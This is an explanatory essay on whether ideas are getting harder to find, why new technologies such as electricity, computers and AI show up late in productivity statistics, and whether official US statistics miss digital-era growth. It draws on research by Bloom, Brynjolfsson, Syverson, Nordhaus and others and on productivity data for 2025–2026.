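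If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth rate g would shrink at the rate βg. With β at 3.4, TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year would fall to 0.75 percent in about 20 years and to 0.4 percent in 50. TFP would keep rising, but no longer exponentially.

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Once it stops, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, calculates what this would mean for the United States. He assumes that 1 percent more researchers eventually raise income per person by a third of 1 percent, and divides the 2 percent growth since the 1950s as follows:

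| Source of growth in income per person | Points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, and only while the population grows. The long-run growth rate in this calculation is therefore about 0.3 percent a year, although the other sources could take decades to run out. Growth in American research employment has already slowed, from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018.

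### Did new technologies only sustain growth?

If ideas become harder to find, growth from older technologies tends to fade, and new inventions are needed to replace it. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may therefore have kept growth near 2 percent, as Jones suggests. The missing acceleration is a puzzle only on the assumption that income would have grown by 2 percent a year without computers and that computers should have added to this. Some of these inventions also gave researchers better instruments, and Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that many of the great inventions automated part of the work of finding new ideas.

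Suppose the contribution of older technologies to annual income growth falls from 2 percentage points to 1 over thirty years, while the contribution of computers rises from zero to 1. Income grows by 2 percent a year throughout. Growth would look the same if computers contributed almost nothing and older technologies kept contributing 2 points. To tell these two cases apart, economists need evidence on what each technology contributed and what would have replaced it.

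Growth accounting shows that information technology contributed heavily to the boom of 1995 to 2004, which is evidence against the view that computers had little effect. It does not show how fast the economy would have grown without them. Jones and Tonetti address that question more directly by simulating an economy that stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Growth slows severely in their simulation, but the size of the slowdown depends on the automation rate they use, which is uncertain.

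If great inventions sustain growth, growth should slow between one wave of them and the next. The slow growth from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s fits this pattern, because electrification was largely complete and computers were still a small part of business capital. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the whole economy rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, despite its long-term decline. But this is a single episode, and oil shocks and other events also affected growth in those decades.

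A better test would compare places or firms that received a technology at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as towns that got electricity early because they were near a dam. If productivity rose faster in the early towns, electricity helped raise it. The comparison would still miss benefits that reached every town at once, such as cheaper goods from electrified factories elsewhere, so it could not show how fast the country would have grown without electricity.

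### Is percentage growth the right measure?

Critics of the research productivity figures often start by questioning the numerator, which is a percentage growth rate. Corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year from 1980 to 2008, while American agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Clancy points out that the gain in bushels was steady, but the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent a year because yields had risen from 100 to 150 bushels per acre.

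The choice of measure matters far more for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors per chip as the first one did, so it unsurprisingly takes many more researchers. Measured by the number of transistors added per chip, each researcher now achieves vastly more than in the early 1970s.

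Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question for income, because its growth is steady in percentage terms. For the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen even when measured by absolute gains. At the study's average growth rate of 1.5 percent, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while its growth rate fell by a little under half. The yearly absolute gain therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, but research effort rose 23-fold.

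Chip density may also be too narrow a measure, because much recent research has aimed at saving energy. However, Nordhaus's series on the cost of computing, which reflects more than density, shows nothing like an 18-fold acceleration.

Clancy cites a different criticism from Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, who argue that progress mostly comes from new kinds of products, as when inventors moved on from breeding faster horses to making cars. Research on each product could then run into diminishing returns even if research as a whole did not. But TFP for the whole economy includes the gains from new products, and research productivity by that measure has had one of the steepest declines.

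Some growth theorists had argued that research productivity could be constant for every product even as it falls in the aggregate, if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers and each product gets no more attention than before. Jones says he worked on the study to answer this argument, which is why it examines individual crops and chips. Bloom and colleagues also followed 469 companies over three decades and found that research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell ninefold on average and rose in only 12 percent of them. Clancy reports that Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

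TFP growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to technology, such as the shift of spending toward services, but these explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Research productivity in the whole economy fell 41-fold while research effort rose 23-fold. Even if ideas had nothing to do with the slowdown in TFP growth, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

Estimates of research effort depend on how economists adjust research spending for rising prices. Scientists' pay has risen faster than consumer prices, so dividing spending by pay gives slower growth in effort and a smaller decline in research productivity. But if the average graduate has become less able as more people attend university, pay for a graduate of the same ability has risen faster than the data show, and the study overstates the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results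 when they divided by GDP per person instead. They also allowed for researchers duplicating each other's work by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68 percent. Under that assumption, research productivity in the whole economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13.

### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues infer β from the gap between research effort and growth without ever observing ideas, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. If farmers stopped buying improved seeds, for example, crop yields would stagnate even if breeders were as inventive as ever.

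Fort and colleagues instead measure ideas by patents. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 onward, so they could examine separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still accompany growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar have risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent tended to get 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it tended to get 4.8 percent more. The relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker has not weakened.

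More patents could mean more trivial ones. To check this, researchers counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay about the 2025 version of the study, reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977.

The decline was in the growth that firms had in common, after accounting for their patents, employment, size and age. The study does not identify the cause. Asterisk favours an explanation based on competition, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones and that lagging firms have become slower to catch up with leaders. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also points to lobbying by large firms to keep competitors out, and to slower labour force growth, which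 reduces the number of new companies.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because patents can remain as easy to obtain while exponential growth requires more and more of them. If a firm has 100 patents and a constant research budget yields 10 more each year, its stock grows by 10 percent in the first year but by only 5 percent once it has 200. The firm still gets as many patents per dollar, and each percentage point of growth in the stock may still raise productivity by the same amount, but it must double its research budget to keep the stock growing at 10 percent. In Fort and colleagues' own data, research spending roughly tripled while the growth predicted by patents stayed fairly constant.

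Ideas could also explain part of the common slowdown. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that firms may now be learning less from one another's inventions. If they are, a firm's own research could be as rewarding to it as in 1977 but add less to other firms' productivity.

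## Delays between new technology and measured productivity

A new technology raises output only after firms have learned to use it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years by then, yet output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. One explanation is that computers did raise productivity, but only after a delay.

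Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argue that delay also explains why AI has not yet raised measured productivity growth. Two other explanations are that AI is overrated, which would make the technologists wrong, and that GDP misses its benefits, which would make the statistics wrong. If there is a delay, both can be right, because investors judge a technology by what it may do in future, while productivity statistics cover only the past.

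### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David described electricity as a precedent for such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors then made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove American factory machinery.

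A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to machines on several floors. The belts all ran at the same speed, and managers had to arrange machines around the shafts instead of in the order the work was done.

The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on as before. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. A manager could then line up machines in the order in which materials passed through them, stop one without stopping the others, and move to a cheaper single-storey building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concluded that the higher output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy savings.

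Factories took decades to switch from steam to electric power. They first used electric motors in about 1884, but steam engines still provided around 80 percent of drive capacity at the turn of the century. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and reached about 78 percent of capacity in 1929. Owners had good reason to wait, because layouts designed for electric motors often required a new building and the old mill still worked.

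*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War, as companies adopted factories designed around electric motors. Total factor productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The labour market also contributed, because immigration from Europe fell after 1914 and wages rose, giving employers more reason to redesign work.

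### The productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt computers have to spend money on training staff, rewriting procedures and developing new products before they see the returns. This spending creates assets that last for years, but the national accounts mostly treat it as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models the resulting error. Measured productivity dips at first, because statisticians count the hours that go into the new assets but not the assets themselves. Later it grows too fast, because the uncounted assets add to measured output. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

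Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make $100,000 of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them stop making goods and spend the year redesigning how the firm works. The redesign is worth the $1 million it cost, and it adds $300,000 of goods a year from then on.

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per employee | Output per employee including the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
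| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $10.3 million | $0 | $103,000 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 14 percent. If the investment is counted as output, productivity stays flat and then rises by 3 percent. This 3 percent rise is the return on a $1 million asset, not TFP growth.

The same accounting works for a whole economy. If hours and ordinary capital stay fixed,

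true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = i(g_I − g_Y) − u·g_U

Here i is unmeasured investment as a share of total output, g_I is the growth of that investment, and g_Y is the growth of measured output. The share of income that the unmeasured assets earn is u, and g_U is the growth of their stock.

Heavy spending on reorganisation hides productivity growth only while that spending is growing quickly. Early on, this unmeasured investment might be 2 percent of output and grow 20 points faster than output, while the assets it creates earn 1 percent of income and grow by 10 percent a year. Leaving out the investment lowers official TFP growth by 0.4 points, and leaving out the assets raises it by 0.1 points, so official growth is 0.3 points too low. Later, investment might grow only as fast as output, while the assets earn 3 percent of income and still grow by 10 percent a year. Official growth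 is then 0.3 points too high.

Official statistics don't record most of these assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred their value from share prices. If investors value a company at $3 million more when it has $1 million more software, the other $2 million may reflect the trained staff and new procedures that make the software useful. The main weakness of this method is that the $2 million may also reflect market power or a stock market bubble.

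"The Productivity J-Curve" found a large and continuing J-curve effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. Its corrected level of American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. The effect for AI was still small but growing.

### Why delay is not enough

The Solow paradox seemed to be over for a few years. American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 in the data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, and information technology accounts for about half of the boom in growth accounting estimates. Growth then dropped to 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, although computing kept getting cheaper. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the researchers had data, and other research suggests that the slowdown began before the financial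 crisis of 2008.

A delay postpones gains without removing them. If cheaper computing raised output after twenty years, growth between 2005 and 2016 would have reflected the progress of 1985 to 1996, when computing costs were falling fast. Once the gains began, they should have continued. The history of electrification doesn't support a much longer delay either. Electric motors took 45 years to go from their first factory use to 78 percent of capacity, and by 2016, 45 years had passed since the first commercial microprocessor was released in 1971.

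Unmeasured investment does not explain the slowdown in productivity growth. The gap between corrected and official TFP widened from 2004 to 2017, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, but growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004. If the 11.3 percent gap that existed by 2004 built up over thirty years, official figures understated growth in that period by nearly 0.4 points a year, and the slowdown is as large with the correction as without it.

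The productivity record makes more sense if reorganising around a new technology brings a one-time gain. A retailer that has computerised its warehouses is permanently more productive, but it cannot computerise them again when a faster chip comes out. The economist Robert Gordon considers the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 a one-off for a similar reason. If so, delay can explain why the boom came so long after the first computers. Computing's falling share of income and the tasks computers did not take over help explain why it ended.

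Defenders of the delay argument reply that such gains can come in waves. Chad Syverson pointed out in 2013 that American productivity growth during electrification sped up from about 1915 to 1924, slowed, and sped up again from 1932 to 1940. But this is one precedent, its second wave began in the Great Depression, and the slowdown between the waves lasted only eight years. If productivity booms now, after a much longer slowdown, AI is a likelier cause than delayed gains from the computers of the 1980s.

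### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace.

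The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 turned out lower, at 2.1 percent, according to the August issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure measures growth in output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. That growth rate equals the average since 1947 and is slower than the 3.0 percent of 2024. CME Group puts 2023 growth at 2.0 percent.

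The table shows quarterly growth at annual rates. The latest figures for quarters up to the start of 2026 come from the August issue, and those for the last two quarters come from the November release.

| Quarter | Earlier official figure (%) | Latest figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | – | −0.9 |
| Q2 2025 | – | 4.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
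| Q3 2026 | – | 3.6 |

Revisions can change whether productivity appears to be booming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported productivity growth of 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, which looked like a continuing boom, but later cut the figure to 1.6 percent. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives growth of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026. That figure will probably rise, because the government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter by 0.9 percentage points. If the whole revision comes from nonfarm business output and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth would be about 4.8 percent. The first published figure for growth over the four quarters ending in that quarter was an ordinary 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

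The longer record gives more support to Brynjolfsson. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, Times of Oman reports. Ma also cites Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. But Brynjolfsson found large gains only among a small group of "power users" who let AI agents carry out whole workflows, and he cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

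The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* argued the same month against the view that AI investment had begun to raise productivity. Output has grown faster than employment by at least 2 percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual. The article's estimate of productivity growth for 2025, 1.9 percent, was closer to the official figure than Brynjolfsson's. It also cited Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco research that found underlying productivity growth close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment surge.

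The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI makes those hours 15 to 30 percent more productive, the 1.6-point increase adds roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considers this estimate too high, because workers may not use all the time they save productively. The data stop in mid-2025, so they do not rule out a larger effect in 2026.

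Changes in the labour market are another possible explanation for rising output per hour. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026) that weak hiring and slow labour force growth were holding down total hours. Tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. If one worker in a hundred leaves a job that produced half the average, output per worker rises by 0.5 percent even though nobody has become more productive. However, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo thinks productivity could be growing even faster if more people moved to jobs that suited them better.

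The J-curve is hard to test because its supporters can interpret strong growth as the payoff from earlier investment and weak growth as a sign that firms are still investing, unless they say in advance when the payoff should come. Evidence on how far firms have reorganised work is more useful. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates how firms substitute between inputs when prices change, and its results suggest that companies have invested too little in reorganising work to get the full benefit of AI. The Economist also cites a survey in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity. If AI does raise productivity, most of the gain is probably still to come.

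### How many quarters would settle it

The quarterly figures themselves give a rough idea of how long the wait will be. From the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, growth averaged 2.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If quarters are independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 1.9/√n. Economists have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in growth, at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the rise is 2.8 times the standard error. For a rise of Δ points, they therefore need

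n = (2.8 × 1.9/Δ)²

| Rise in annual productivity growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 114 | 28 |
| 1.0 point | 29 | 7 |
| 1.2 points (from 1.5 to 2.7 percent) | 20 | 5 |
| 1.5 points | 13 | 3 |

If growth rose to Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent at the start of 2025, the data would probably confirm it around the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.4 percent over the seven quarters so far, with a 95 percent range from about 1 to nearly 4 percent, which includes both the old rate and his estimate. An effect as small as the one The Economist calculated could go undetected in the national figures for decades.

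These detection times are probably too short, because the calculation assumes the old growth rate is known exactly and ignores recessions and data revisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared growth in 40 quarters of the boom with growth in the 48 that followed, and their test result implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With that much variation, detecting a rise of 1.2 points would take eight years instead of five. But a strong rebound often follows a weak quarter, as in early 2025, and the wait is shorter to the extent that such swings cancel out.

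A lasting rise in national productivity could have causes other than AI, so economists would also need to compare similar firms that reorganised around AI at different times.

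## Whether official statistics miss the growth

If delay explains the missing acceleration, most of the gains from new technology are still to come. Kurzweil came to believe instead that people already enjoy the gains but GDP leaves them out.

The claim that official statistics miss growth can mean two things. One is that statisticians apply GDP's rules badly. If a phone gets better and the price index does not fully reflect it, the agency overstates inflation and understates real output, an error known as quality bias. The other is that the rules themselves are wrong, because GDP counts what buyers pay and ignores consumer surplus, the value they get beyond that price. Better price indexes would reduce quality bias, but even with perfect indexes, GDP would leave out the value of a free map that saves a driver an hour.

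### Constant and rising bias

Official statistics can hide an acceleration in growth only if the amount of growth they miss each year is rising. If measured growth is 2 percent a year and the statistics always miss another 1 point, true growth is a constant 3 percent. Over 50 years, income rises 4.4-fold instead of the measured 2.7-fold, so people end up much richer than the statistics suggest even though growth has not accelerated.

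Official statistics also missed many benefits of new technology before the internet. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) reports that American price collectors added video recorders and mobile phones to the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80 percent. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission reviewed the index and estimated that it missed improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5 percent a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that GDP omits many benefits of today's technologies, but think the same was undoubtedly true in earlier eras.

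Measurement error could reconcile Kurzweil's forecast with official statistics only if the bias had risen enormously. In Kling's version of the forecast, productivity grows by 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015. Measured output per hour in American business grew by 1.4 percent a year from 2004 to 2014, so statisticians would have had to miss more than 5 percentage points of growth a year.

### Mainframes, photographs and replaced products

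Kurzweil illustrates the missing value with the IBM 7094 he used as a student, which MIT bought in 1963 for $3.1 million, or about $30 million in 2023 prices. In a passage that FAI quotes, he writes that a smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet counts in official statistics for only the few hundred dollars its buyer paid.

GDP at current prices does not adjust for improvements in computer performance, but real GDP does. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has long made this adjustment using hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory. Cheaper computing therefore raises measured real output, though chain weighting limits its effect as prices fall.

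Phones are a better example of quality bias. Nordhaus reports that in 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones. It has since introduced one. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, used photography to argue that official figures miss Silicon Valley's achievements. People took about 80 billion photos worldwide in 2000, when film and developing cost around 50 cents a picture. By 2015 they took 1.6 trillion, at almost no cost per picture. Spending on film and developing collapsed, so photography contributed less to GDP even though people took 20 times as many pictures.

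Valuing the 2015 photos at the old price of 50 cents each would overstate their worth, at $800 billion, because nobody would have taken that many at that price. Nordhaus roughly estimates the extra surplus at $25 billion in 2015. That is a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP, so if it built up over 15 years, it added about a hundredth of a percentage point to annual growth. He also cites Jerry Hausman's estimate that adding mobile phones to the price index late biased telecommunications prices by about 2 percentage points a year for a decade. Since communications are a small part of spending, this bias would lower measured growth in total consumption by only 0.05 percentage points.

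A broader source of bias is the replacement of old products by new ones. When a rival's better product drives an old one off the market, price collectors can no longer track the old one. They often assume that its quality-adjusted price changed at the same rate as those of surviving products. Suppose survivors' prices rise by 2 percent, and a tenth of spending goes to replacements that are 4 percent cheaper, after adjusting for quality, than the products they replaced. True inflation is 1.4 percent, but measured inflation is 2 percent, so measured growth is 0.6 percentage points too low.

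Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated the size of this error in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). They could not observe quality directly, so they used market shares. If new businesses win more of the market than closing businesses gave up, they must offer better value than the survivors do. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between products,

missing growth = (percentage fall in survivors' market share) / (σ − 1)

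With σ at 4, a fall of 1.6 percent in a year implies about 0.5 points of missing growth. Aghion and colleagues applied the method to employment records for American businesses and found that missing growth averaged 0.54 points a year between 1983 and 2013. Official statistics understated growth throughout, by 0.52 points a year up to 1995, 0.48 points in the following decade and 0.65 points from 2006. Measured productivity growth fell by 1.7 points between the last two periods, so the increase in missing growth explains about a tenth of the slowdown.

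### Did quality bias grow after 2004?

Byrne and colleagues tested whether worsening measurement had created the slowdown. They rebuilt the price indexes for computers and communications equipment from detailed product studies. They then made more speculative corrections for software and specialised equipment, and added investment that the national accounts omit, such as staff training and reorganisation.

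Researchers have found serious errors in the official price indexes for computing equipment. From 2010 the index for personal computers moved almost exactly with their average selling price, which implied that computers of a given price had stopped improving. The producer price index for storage equipment had fallen by 12 percent a year since 1993, while the price per gigabyte of hard drives had fallen by 35 percent a year. For computers and related equipment overall, the official index fell 8 percentage points a year too slowly during the boom and 12 points a year too slowly afterwards.

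But the United States was making far fewer of these products by then. Computers and communications equipment made up 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s and only 0.5 percent in 2014. If the errors for computers apply to the whole group, the missing growth was about 0.23 points a year in the earlier period (0.029 × 8) and 0.06 points at the end of the later one (0.005 × 12). When statisticians underestimate the quality of an imported computer, they understate both investment and imports, and the two errors cancel out in GDP.

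The table shows the effect of all these corrections on output per hour in American business.

| Period | Published growth (% a year) | Correction (points) | Corrected growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1995 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 0.49 | 3.75 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

The corrections increase the slowdown from 1.8 points to 2.1. Byrne and colleagues also considered faster internet connections, online shopping, fracking, and cheap imports that the statistics had missed. Adjusting for these lowers growth by about 0.1 points in the boom and raises it by about 0.1 points afterwards, so the slowdown is still slightly larger than in the published figures.

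Correcting for missed growth in investment goods can even lower estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose statisticians miss 2 points of annual growth in investment, and investment is 20 percent of output. They then understate output growth by 0.4 points. But the capital stock also eventually grows 2 points faster than they measure, and if capital earns 35 percent of income, that faster growth accounts for an extra 0.7 points of output growth. True TFP growth is therefore 0.3 points lower than measured.

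This evidence is weakest for software and specialised equipment. Few studies track their prices, yet they made up about two-thirds of information technology investment by the end of the period. Byrne and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if, only after 2004, software prices had fallen 5 percentage points a year faster than reported. This added just 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth. The slowdown also appeared in about two-thirds of industries, including retailing and most of manufacturing, where output is comparatively easy to measure.

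In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing for the slowdown to be an illusion. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, annual GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per person. To account for that output, the industries that make and service digital technology would have to have grown several times as fast as the statistics show.

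Syverson also compared countries. If uncounted digital output explained the slowdown, the countries that made or used the most digital technology should have slowed the most. Dozens of countries slowed, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they made or used.

### Uncounted gains in the companies that use computers

Quality bias also matters less for products that businesses buy from each other. Nordhaus gives the example of an airline that uses internet services to fill its planes more efficiently. Even if statisticians badly underestimate those services, they still count the extra passengers carried with the same measured inputs, so the gain appears as higher productivity in air travel.

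Nordhaus used detailed accounts for 2002 to see how much technology spending this argument covers. Americans bought $1,217 billion of domestic output from 11 information technology industries that year, about 11 percent of GDP. Businesses bought 77 percent of it and consumers 23 percent. He concluded that official figures for business output or productivity capture most of the benefit.

To get an upper limit for the consumer part, he supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these purchases, which are about 2.5 percent of GDP, by 10 percentage points a year. His 2017 draft puts the effect on aggregate growth at 0.025 points, but 2.5 percent of 10 is 0.25. That is about a seventh of the slowdown after 2004, which is more than the negligible effect he describes. Correcting the error would reduce the measured slowdown by that much only if the whole error had appeared after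 2004.

The 77 percent share overstates how much is safe from mismeasurement, because it includes computers and software that companies buy as investment, which is part of GDP. If a bank buys an American-made server that is better than its price index shows, measured GDP is too low, whatever happens later to the bank's productivity. The corrections by Byrne and colleagues cover this case. The split also predates smartphones and video streaming, which have probably raised the consumer share.

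The airline argument implies that if companies were receiving large unmeasured improvements in technology, TFP should have accelerated in the industries that use it. Nordhaus looked for this acceleration in detailed industry figures from 1987 to 2014, concentrating on industries with well-measured output. Only computers and electronics stood out. Some of the industries that accelerated most, such as data processing, used a lot of information technology, but others, such as fishing, did not.

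The test cannot detect gains in finance or health care, where output is hard to measure, or gains that go straight to consumers. In well-measured industries, it is strong evidence against a hidden revolution in business technology, which should have raised the productivity of airlines, steelmakers and farms above its usual trend but has not.

### What free services are worth

Fixing the price indexes would not add the value of free services to GDP. A search engine earns its money from advertisers, and the national accounts treat advertising as a cost of making the products advertised. Rachel Soloveichik has proposed counting free media, including print and broadcasting, as something households buy by watching advertisements. That would raise the level of American GDP by about 0.5 percent. Byrne and colleagues calculate that it would change annual productivity growth by less than 0.01 percentage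 points, because advertising is a small and fairly stable part of the economy.

Advertising revenue can be a tiny fraction of what users gain. Kurzweil values social media by the time people spend on it. American users spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020, which was worth $287 billion a year at the minimum wage. The same method gives more than $1 trillion for all social media, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue.

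The consumer surplus from an hour on Facebook is the difference between its value and the value of the next best use of that hour. Someone who gives up Facebook can watch television or see friends instead. The hours people spend on Facebook therefore don't measure the surplus, which may be far less than an hour's wage for each hour.

Choice experiments measure this difference more directly. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked American users of Facebook whether they would give up the site for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment, and estimated the payment that half would accept. To encourage honest answers, they said they would carry out the choices of about one in 200 participants. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. These monthly amounts come to roughly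 $500 a year, a third of what Kurzweil's method implies per user.

They also asked people what they would accept to lose whole categories of service for a year, this time without carrying out the choices.

| Service | Median payment to give it up for a year (2017) |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
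| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

These answers are the best evidence that GDP misses something large. They add up to about $32,000, more than half of US GDP per person at the time. Syverson had found that even the largest earlier estimate of the internet's surplus was less than a third of the missing $3 trillion. A gain of $32,000 for every American adult would far exceed that missing amount.

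There are good reasons not to add up the amounts people would demand to give up each online service. People tend to demand much more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Someone who could not do their job without email will include their salary in the amount they demand, and GDP already counts what that job produces. Losing search engines would also be less painful for someone who still had maps and online shopping than for someone who had lost those too.

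Even taken at face value, the answers do not explain the slowdown. Search and email account for four-fifths of the total, and both were in wide use by 2004, so much of their value arrived during the boom, when measured growth was already fast. Americans in 1950 might also have demanded a large sum to give up electricity or running water, and GDP did not count the value of those services beyond their price either.

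Brynjolfsson and four co-authors later proposed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). It adds the yearly increase in surplus from new and free goods to GDP growth. Economists treat a new good as if it had existed the year before at a price just high enough that nobody bought it, and count its arrival as a fall from that price. Including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. That is a lot for one free product, but making up the 1.8-point slowdown would take 16 to 36 such products, all arriving after 2004.

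An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh valued the time people spend on free digital services and found that the consumer surplus from them grew by an average of $25.2 billion a year between 2002 and 2011. Byrne and colleagues put this at about 0.3 percentage points of business output a year, but argue that it does not belong in measures of productivity. When a parent buys a football and plays with their children, the play is valuable too, but the national accounts count only the ball. The extra 0.3 points should count in judging whether people live better, but the gains do not help to pay wages, taxes or debts.

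### The case for a rising bias

The strongest claims that the error is growing come from the economist Leonard Nakamura, formerly of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* (Nakamura, 2020) argues that official figures may understate growth by 2 percentage points a year or more, and that the error has risen by nearly 1 percentage point this century. Unlike Byrne and Syverson, Nakamura compares recent years with the period before 1995, so the boom counts as part of the internet's effect.

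Several of Nakamura's examples come from large technology companies. If Amazon sells a book for less than a shop does, statisticians treat the lower price as a sign of worse service, although many customers prefer home delivery. When Apple designs a phone in California and has it made in China, statisticians add the finished phone to GDP as consumption and subtract it as an import, but they don't count the design work that Apple sends abroad as an export. Nakamura also points to hospitals and schools, which take a growing share of spending and whose improvements the accounts barely measure.

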